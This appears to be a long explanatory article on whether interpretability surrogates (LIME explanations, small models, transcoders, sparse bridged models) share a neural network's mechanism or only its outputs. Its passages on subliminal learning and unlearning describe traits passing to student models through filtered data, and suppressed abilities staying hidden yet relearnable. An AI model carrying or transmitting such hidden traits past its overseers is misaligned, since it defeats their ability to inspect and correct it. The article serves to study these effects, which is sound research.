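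The researchers measured fidelity by altering the input, running the larger model on the altered copies, and counting how often the explanation predicted its answers. Explanations computed on small models were over 90% as faithful as those computed on GPT-4o itself. When the task was to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, explanations from the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 predicted 89% of GPT-4o's answers.

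Some small models failed. Explanations from the half-billion-parameter Qwen predicted 99% of that model's own answers but only 26% of GPT-4o's, which is worse than tossing a coin. Liu and colleagues therefore first test a small model's explanations on a sample from the task, and then use them only for inputs on which both models give the same answer. When a small model passed the sample test, its explanations were almost always good enough on the full task.

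Liu and colleagues also used the small models' explanations to decide which worked examples to delete from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. These explanations allowed about 92% as much deletion as GPT-4o's own. In another test, a sentiment prompt contained planted misleading examples. Removing the examples marked as harmful in the small models' explanations restored GPT-4o's accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using its own explanations and 87.1% after random deletion.

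This is good evidence that large and small models often depend on the same parts of a prompt, but LIME and Kernel SHAP use only inputs and outputs, so it tells us nothing about the steps between prompt and answer. High fidelity scores are also fairly easy to get. If most alterations leave GPT-4o's answer unchanged, an explanation can score well by predicting the original answer nearly every time.

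A stricter measure, which also counts shifts in a model's preference that leave its answer the same, gives lower figures. Chlenski and colleagues used such a measure to compare how deleting text affects eleven language models. The effects of deleting sentences matched less closely across models than the answers did. For single words, the median squared correlation between models was only 0.17.

But agreement was much better for some prompts than for others. Chlenski and colleagues used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. For the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. For the remaining prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts with better agreement.

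Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing a surrogate at the same level as the claim it is meant to support. Agreement between the surrogate's answers and GPT-4o's can support a claim about GPT-4o's answers, and deleting sentences can support a claim about which sentences affect its answers, but neither test can support a claim about its internal steps.

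## Shared mechanism, and networks that agree in output without it

Anyone who claims that a surrogate works the same way as a network has to define "the same way." Computer scientists face a simple form of this problem whenever two programs do the same job.

### Same function and same algorithm

Three common sorting methods put the list 3, 1, 4, 2 in order by different routes.

- Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. The sorted part grows from 3 to 1 3, then 1 3 4, then 1 2 3 4.
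- Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Here 3 1 and 4 2 become 1 3 and 2 4, which merge into 1 2 3 4.
- Quicksort picks an item, say the 3, and separates the smaller items from the larger ones. It then sorts each group and joins them around the 3.

All three give the same output for every list of numbers but take different amounts of work. For 1,000 numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than 9,000.

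The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. He wanted to know when a computer program is a model of human thought, and he treated patterns of time and effort as evidence of strong equivalence. The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar distinction with his three levels of analysis. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) summarises these as what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how the solution is physically realised. Weakly equivalent systems agree on the first level, and strongly equivalent systems also agree on the second. A person using merge sort to order cards by hand and a chip running the same algorithm differ only on the third.

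The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argue that a model explains a mechanism only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism and the dependencies among them correspond to causal relations among the parts. The parallel circuit from the earlier example meets this condition for the mass on its spring, but nobody has shown that the loan tree meets it for the bank's network.

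As a working definition, two systems share a mechanism, at a stated level of description, if each intermediate step of one has a counterpart in the other, the counterparts take corresponding values for every input, and changing a step affects later steps in the same way as changing its counterpart does. A surrogate is mechanistically faithful if it shares the network's mechanism in this sense.

Whether two systems share a mechanism can depend on the level of description, so the level has to be stated. Merge sort and quicksort both divide the list, sort the parts and combine them, so at that level they share a mechanism. At a slightly finer level they don't, because merge sort compares items while combining the parts and quicksort compares them while dividing the list. A coarse enough description, such as "rearrange the items until they are in order", fits every sorting method and adds nothing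 to the statement that they compute the same function.

### Two ways to add on a dial

The definition can be hard to apply, for example to neural networks that do modular addition, which is addition on a dial. On a 12-hour dial, 10 plus 3 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. One network had ordinary attention, and another had its attention fixed to weight all positions equally. Both learned the task and represented the numbers as points on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two networks then used different algorithms.

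The 12-hour dial is enough to explain both algorithms. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 3 is at 90 degrees and 5 is at 150. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles to get 240 degrees, which is 8. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points. Their midpoint is in the direction of 120 degrees, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling 120 also gives 240 degrees. This works for sums past 12 too. The midpoint of 9 and 11 is at 300 degrees, and doubling that gives 600, which is one full turn plus 240. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 8 therefore fall on a single line through the centre. Other sums have other lines, which divide the disc into slices.

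The two methods need different operations. Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y. Attention can multiply, but a network with fixed attention has to rely on its ReLU units. These can compute absolute values, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), and absolute values are enough to double an angle approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

Averaging has a weakness that adding angles lacks. The midpoint of two opposite points is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. On the dial, 1 and 7 add up to 8 while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint. Nearly opposite points have a midpoint close to the centre, where a small error can change its direction. The weakness appears in the scores that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer c for the inputs a and b:

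clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, 30 degrees on the dial. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The table gives the margin between the right answer, 8, and the closest alternatives, 7 and 9.

| Inputs | Midpoint's distance from centre | Lead of 8, clock | Lead of 8, pizza |
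|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1 and 7 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

With 59 numbers, no two points are exactly opposite, but the most nearly opposite pairs have a midpoint only 0.03 from the centre. The trained network avoids this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with a single circle, it answered only 32.8% of the sums correctly. With three circles it reached 91.4%, and the clock network reached 100%.

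The two networks give the same answers but different scores. For pairs of inputs a fixed distance apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varied, relative to its variation over all pairs. The pizza formula predicts a low ratio, because distance determines the score in that formula. The ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. After the researchers isolated a circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

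The answers alone would give an outsider no sign of any of this. The scores would give some evidence, but the outsider would need both formulas to interpret it. Someone who knew only the clock formula might take 75% as a fairly good fit. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same problem with artificial scores. Wave patterns of the clock type explained 81% of the variation in scores built from the pizza algorithm, and vice versa.

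### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, several whole numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

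In the trained networks, the input to a typical first-layer neuron is a wave in a plus a wave of the same frequency in b. Such a neuron is active only when the answer lies in a particular set of numbers. If the frequency shares a factor with the size of the dial, the numbers in the set all have the same remainder. Otherwise, the set is looser, and its numbers are close together on that neuron's circle. The output layer adds up the neurons' contributions, and the right answer gets the highest total because it belongs to every active neuron's set.

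This description covers more than the networks' ability to add correctly. McCracken and colleagues used it to derive that a network needs only about as many frequencies as the logarithm of the dial's size, and the counts in trained clock, pizza and attention-free networks closely followed that curve. They also replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks up to four layers deep, and accuracy did not fall across a wide range of training conditions. They accept that clock and pizza circuits may differ in detail, as two programs can search a graph in the same order while storing their data differently.

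Later in 2025, several of the same researchers disputed the finer difference too, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded the networks Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined groups of neurons that share a frequency. In the clock network, the inputs to those neurons filled a disc, just as in the pizza network. The inputs would have traced a circle if the clock network had already added the angles. The researchers then trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. On a measure where 0 means identical, the patterns for the two kinds of attention differed by 0.02, while each differed by about 0.1 from the pattern in a network with no attention. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

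Zhong and colleagues measured different scores in the two networks, so the networks can't be the same in every respect. But they may follow the same procedure and differ only in how strongly their scores depend on the distance between the inputs. Both research groups had full access to the weights of very small networks doing a fully understood mathematical task, and they still disagreed about whether there were one or two algorithms. The claim that a surrogate shares a network's mechanism is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level of description. A surrogate that narrowed down the answer by remainders could match all these networks at McCracken and colleagues' level and still be wrong about what happens on the circles.

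### One picture from two differently organised networks

Networks that draw pictures are a clearer case of equal outputs with different internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses networks that take a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and output that pixel's colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces one image, which shows the network's whole behaviour on that grid. Each hidden unit's activations also form an image, so a reader can inspect the network unit by unit.

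One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the program made the next generation by randomly altering the networks that drew them. After many generations this produced a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues gave random weights to a network with the same layers and units and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical.

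In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units' images are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers without it. Changing one weight in the evolved network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink, while changing a weight in the trained network only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation", meaning that it represents one regularity in several separate places and mixes together features that could vary independently.

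The trained network might contain the same features in different coordinates, just as a change of variables can hide that two quantities don't interact. To check this, Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with other coordinates for the activations and with random directions of change in the weights. Still, only the evolved network's skull varied in meaningful ways. The uniqueness theorems for tanh networks don't rule out this internal difference, because the two skull networks mix several activation functions and were matched only on a grid of pixels.

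Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that differences of this kind affect what happens when training continues. Their simplest case is the function |x|, and two formulas show the idea:

y = k·(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) and y = k₁·ReLU(x) + k₂·ReLU(−x)

If k, k₁ and k₂ are all 1, both formulas give |x| for every x. Halving the slope for positive inputs by adjusting only these constants halves the first formula's output everywhere, but the second's only for positive inputs.

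Real training moves all the weights at once, and networks trained from scratch are much less tidy than either formula. Lehman and Stanley compared such networks with one they built by hand to compute |x| symmetrically. They trained both on positive inputs only, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, then tested them on negative inputs. The hand-built network kept the original function far better if the slope changed in small steps. It had no advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which does not fit its symmetry. Similarly, after 30 rounds of training on part of the image, the evolved picture networks still drew the rest well, while the conventionally trained ones had degraded. Both kinds degraded when the new target had an X painted on one side of the skull.

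It is less clear how much of this applies to large models. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 correctly totalled pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it did not use the same procedure for both. GPT-4 gets such questions right, but Kumar and colleagues reply that a fractured network could also give right answers everywhere, as their skull network does. That is true, but it also means that nobody can tell from right answers whether GPT-4's internals are fractured.

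### Whether networks converge on common representations

Many researchers expect the opposite from large models. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike internally as they grow and improve, even if one learns from images and another from text. On this view, their representations all approach the statistical structure of the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the prediction to people. If the hypothesis is right, whatever makes models more alike should also make them more similar to recorded brain activity.

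The main evidence comes from comparing neighbours. Suppose an image model processes 1,000 photographs and a language model processes their captions. For each photograph and its caption, a researcher lists the ten nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the items with the most similar activations. If the two lists share three items on average, the overlap is 30%, compared with about 1% by chance. Other measures compare the similarities among all the items at once.

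Such scores can rise without convergence. Larger models and searching many layers for a good match can both inflate similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues used random permutations to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance, and corrected for it. The rise with model size then largely disappeared from the global measures but remained in the overlap of neighbours (summarised in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026). As model size increased, the models increasingly placed the same items close together, but the distances between items did not become much more similar.

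Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the global trend when applied to the best match over many layers, so global convergence is still an open question. Opinions on the overall evidence vary widely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that there is no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation, and argues for studying what a representation does within the whole system.

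That last point limits how much convergence could support the argument about surrogates. The comparisons concern how a model arranges its inputs at some layer, which is only one part of a mechanism. The clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles, so each number could have the same neighbours in both networks, even though the computations that follow differ. The results also concern large models trained on broad data, so they don't contradict the skull experiment, in which a network learned a single image. Kumar and colleagues think training on many skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry once.

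### What training on outputs copies

A more direct way to find out what information a network's outputs carry is to train a second network on them and examine the result. Researchers call this training distillation, the first network the teacher, and the second the student.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied "unlearning", the attempt to remove an ability from a trained model. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens (word pieces) of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. The English-only model was the teacher for two students, one that started as the bilingual model and one that started from random weights. Both students learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly on English and Korean text.

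The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started as the bilingual model picked up Korean quickly. The student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher, which had never seen any Korean. Training the first student to match the teacher's outputs had hidden its ability in Korean without removing it. A second experiment, with addition and subtraction in place of English and multiplication and division in place of Korean, showed the same pattern.

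Lee and colleagues also tested teachers that had a hidden ability. They suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with three standard unlearning methods, then trained a fresh student on each suppressed model's outputs. The students behaved like their teachers but relearned Korean much more slowly, so most of the hidden ability had not passed to them. Other students started as a copy of the suppressed model with its weights shrunk and mixed with random noise. Adding more noise made these students relearn Korean more slowly, but distilling them took more compute.

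Work on "subliminal learning" seems to point the other way. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait that its training data never mentions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers, the researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait, and a student trained on the numbers comes to prefer owls too. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started as the same model. Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about.

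Blank and colleagues found that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the numbers produces a similar shift in the student. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the trait. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. In this case, training on outputs copied part of the teacher's internal process, but the direction means the same thing in the student only because both models started out identical. Directions taken from one model gave little or no help in predicting the biased text of an unrelated model.

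A closely related start helps a great deal but is not strictly required. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used versions of Pythia, a small language model that its developers trained several times with different initial weights and data orders. For each pairing, they counted the runs in which the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median rise in that probability among the successful runs, in percentage points.

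| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All these success rates were well above chance. Part of the signal is how often each number appears, which is simpler than a hidden internal trace. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small additions to the weights, but Tang and colleagues also obtained it in Pythia by training all the weights.

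The two sets of experiments are consistent if a student's internals depend heavily on its initial weights. Training on outputs changes a student only as much as is needed to match them. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher already has most of the mechanism, so training it to match a small change in the teacher's outputs can also reproduce the corresponding internal change. A student that starts from fresh weights has to develop its own way of producing the outputs, and it may lack any part of the teacher's mechanism that the outputs don't require.

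Most surrogates are in the second position, and a decision tree doesn't even have weights that could start near the network's. Suppose the bank's network once relied on applicants' postcodes, and its developers then trained it until postcodes no longer affected its decisions. A tree fitted to the new decisions would have no test on postcodes, and would accurately describe how the network now behaves. But the bank couldn't tell from the tree that the network might still contain the old use of postcodes in suppressed form, or that a little further training on new loans could bring it back.

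## Surrogates matched to a network layer by layer

A surrogate fitted only to a network's outputs may compute them differently from the network. Researchers can also require it to match the network's activations at each layer, which might rule out some of these differences. For example, insertion sort and merge sort produce the same final list but different intermediate lists, so a program that had to match merge sort's list after every step would probably have to be merge sort. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses sorting to explain why matching a network one layer at a time limits how much a surrogate's mechanism can differ from the network's. Olah also built an example in which a surrogate matched this way still works differently from its target.

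### How a transcoder stands in for one layer

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary hidden units, then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to a list of numbers for each position, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The MLP's units are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things.

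A transcoder is a surrogate for one MLP. It also has a single layer of hidden units, which researchers call features, but it has many more of them and only a few are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by two equations. For an MLP input x, the feature activations z and the transcoder's output TC(x) are

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

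TC(x) = W_dec·z + b_dec

The encoder weights W_enc determine which inputs activate each feature, and the decoder weights W_dec determine what an active feature adds to the output. Training adjusts both to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·(sum of the activations in z).

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less accurate.

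The sparse autoencoder, an older tool, has the same form as a transcoder but reconstructs its own input, so it describes what information a set of activations contains. A transcoder reproduces what a layer does to its input, so it can be wrong about the computation even if each of its features is easy to understand. Olah admits he underappreciated this change when researchers adopted transcoders.

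Transcoders are useful because they make the connections between features simple. A feature's direct effect on one in a later layer, at the same position, is its activation multiplied by a fixed number, which researchers can calculate from the transcoders' weights without running any text. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated which word pieces would most strongly activate one feature. The list included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the feature seems to detect mainly Polish surnames. To measure fidelity, the team replaced one MLP with a transcoder and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

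### Replacing every MLP at once

At the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ·x_ℓ),

where JumpReLU leaves numbers above a threshold unchanged and turns the rest into zero. The estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up the contributions of features from that layer and every earlier one:

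ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ·a₁ + W_dec,2→ℓ·a₂ + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ·a_ℓ.

Training minimises the squared error ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖², summed over the layers, plus the sparsity penalty

λ·Σ tanh(c·‖W_dec,i‖·a_i),

summed over all the features. Here c is a constant and ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the vector made by joining all of feature i's outputs end to end. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts active features.

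Substituting these estimates for the real MLP outputs turns the original network into a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer language model, using 10 million features. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They chose prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

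The mismatches arise partly because each layer of the replacement model receives slightly wrong output from earlier layers, so errors build up. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar problem in an image classifier, where replacing only the late layers kept performance close to the original but replacing all layers at all positions did not. Agreement can be much higher on narrower material. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement model for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model had the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts.

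To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed and added a constant to each layer to correct the transcoder's error on that prompt. Every activation and output then equals the original's. This agreement isn't evidence of a shared mechanism, because the corrections guarantee it. The researchers compare the result to an approximation that matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

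They used this corrected model to graph how the active features influence one another and the output. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has a path from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group to features that promote that word's initial letter.

### What happened when researchers disturbed the features

Ameisen and colleagues treated such graphs as hypotheses and tested them by intervention. Across 20 prompts, they switched off features one at a time in the original model and recorded the effect on later features. The influence strengths in the graphs ranked these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. However, when attention is fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next one is nearly certain to agree with the graph, so such tests are informative mainly about whether the indirect effects agree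 too.

They also disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Transcoders with more features reconstructed the activations better but did not match the original model's mechanism more closely, since their responses to disturbances were slightly less accurate in direction and much less accurate in size.

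The graphs also leave out how the attention patterns arise. Ameisen and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph for its correct answer, B, mainly showed the influence of a feature for text that follows "(b)". It did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because the model used attention for that step.

### A surrogate that memorises what its target does not

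Olah's example uses a network whose mechanism is known exactly. It outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two ReLU units per input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

In the training data, each x_i is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learns features almost identical to the network's own units. Olah then replaced about 5% of the data with copies of a single point, p, which is 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now developed a feature that responds specifically to p and outputs p:

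p·ReLU(λ·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b),

where λ is now the feature's input weight. The network has no unit like this and does not treat p as special.

The sparsity penalty explains the change. Copying the network faithfully requires three active features at p, one for each input that equals 1. With λ = 10 and b = 29, the new feature has an activation of 10·3 − 29 = 1 at p, and its output is exactly right. It replaces these three features, which saves two active features on one example in twenty. The other features must have an activation of 0 at p, and Olah found that they had rotated to achieve this. A feature such as ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃) still detects x₁ when the other two inputs are 0, but gives 0 at p.

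The saving grows with both the weight on sparsity and the frequency of the repeated point. Olah varied the two and found that their product determined whether such features formed. A memorising feature in a transcoder may be accurate, since real networks probably do memorise some of their training data. The feature alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether the network memorised the text or only the transcoder did.

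If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.95, the network's first output falls to 0.95 and the other two stay at 1, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising feature's activation falls to 10·2.95 − 29 = 0.5, which halves its contribution to all three outputs, so each of the surrogate's outputs depends on all three inputs.

Mathematicians collect such local slopes in a table called the Jacobian, J, which lists how much each output changes when each input moves a little. Olah added a penalty for any difference between the two Jacobians:

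‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖².

Calculating every slope in a large layer would take a great deal of computation. It takes less to choose a random direction, compare how the two systems respond to a small push in that direction, and repeat for many directions. With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the first three inputs remained somewhat rotated.

Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to treat all of it with low confidence. Training can satisfy the new penalty by creating unwanted features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty, but they have steep slopes. A penalty closer to a count of active features reduces this problem. A perfect match may also be undesirable in real networks. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other purposes,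 its Jacobian has one large component for that feature and nine small ones for the other purposes, and a readable surrogate should probably ignore the nine.

Existing transcoders for larger models could match the MLP's Jacobian more closely. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons matched its Jacobian better than the transcoders did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity. Features that closely resembled single neurons accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' match.

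### Two steps collapsed into one

A cross-layer transcoder can also skip a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a network built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0; if they are equal, both are 0. Units g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer then computes

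i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. This happens on four of the 16 possible inputs.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of these each detected one of the inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the final answer directly, so the transcoder had become a lookup table. A reader would conclude that the network computes its answer in one step from a, b, c and d, but the second layer actually computes it from e, f, g and h. An ordinary transcoder for each layer, which cannot write to later layers, recovered both steps.

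For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, a faithful account needs three active features, for e, g and i, but a single lookup feature can write all three values. The penalty depends on the length of the vector that joins a feature's outputs, so it is at most twice as large for a feature with four equally large outputs as for a feature with one. In general, N such outputs multiply the length by √N. The researchers suggest penalizing each layer's output separately, though someone who tried this on the language model Qwen 3 reported little difference in how the active features were spread across layers.

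Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case of the same problem. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they used a separate transcoder for each layer and found a chain of seven Copenhagen features, along with Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at layer 1 and did not show the mutual reinforcement. Shorter paths make graphs easier to read, and the layers may sometimes be repeating a single computation. But if the features also reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

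### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If cross-layer transcoders tend to take such shortcuts, their active features should be concentrated in early layers. The Boolean network paper found this in GPT-2 small, where the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained together on the same text, had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also traced the influences on the top prediction of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for several dozen prompts. Nearly all the influence came from the first two layers when they used cross-layer transcoders, but it accumulated steadily with depth when they used separate ones.

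The two kinds of graph can also support different explanations of the same prediction. The MIT licence, a standard text in many software projects, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". When Gemma 2 predicts "sell" there, the layer-by-layer transcoders show general features for lists of present-tense verbs and features for words related to selling. The verb features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these verb features and suggested that the model had memorised the text.

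This evidence is indirect because nobody knows Gemma 2's true mechanism. The interventions show that the model's output is sensitive to the verb features, which supports the layer-by-layer account. But the model may still rely on a shallow memorised association, with the layer-by-layer transcoders adding intermediate steps it doesn't use. A lookup table is also much easier to build for 16 inputs than for ordinary text.

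Some commenters on this work questioned whether an unfaithful surrogate matters if it still predicts the network correctly. One said they cared about unfaithfulness only when it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and proposed testing the Boolean example on values other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers replied that two different mechanisms can give the same output for every input, as repeated addition and the school method of multiplication do.

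The Boolean network itself can illustrate both positions. Here is a one-step formula for its final output, simpler than the trained transcoder but based on the same kind of lookup:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

Each term recognises one of the four true inputs.

| Test | Two-step network | One-step formula |
|---|---|---|
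| a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = −0.8, c = 0.9, d = −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| a = 3, b = c = d = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, with e held at 0 | 0 | 1 |

The formula and the network agree for all values between −1 and 1, not just on the 16 inputs, so a test of intermediate values would miss the difference. They disagree on some inputs outside that range, where the formula would also fail the commenter's criterion. They also disagree on an ordinary input when someone holds e at 0. Anyone who wants to predict the effect of changing the network's internals therefore has a practical reason to care about its mechanism.

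### Building the correspondence into the surrogate

Transcoders copy a network's layers after training. Another approach is to train a complete second network with readable parts, while tying its activations to those of the first. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* does this with a sparse language model, trained with most of its weights forced to zero. "Bridges" link it to an ordinary, or dense, model, whose weights are nearly all nonzero. The bridge before each attention block and each MLP has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates back.

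Training combines three goals: the sparse model must predict text, the bridges must translate accurately, and hybrids of the two models must produce outputs close to the dense model's. To run a hybrid, the researchers run one model up to some layer, translate its activations, and run the remaining layers of the other model. This tests more than whether the activations are similar, because the later layers of one model must be able to use what the earlier layers of the other produced.

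In a pair of four-layer models, the researchers found a number in the sparse model's residual stream that indicates whether a string of code opened with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then calculated the change that would give the sparse model's number the value it has for a single one. They translated this change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In another example, they changed the representation of whether a line of code should end in a colon, as "while True" should but "return True" shouldn't. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

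These results are better evidence than matching outputs, because the researchers identified a step in the surrogate and its counterpart in the target, and changing the counterpart had the expected effect. But there are only a few such results. The researchers used small models and simple tasks, chose both numbers by hand, and describe the work as preliminary.

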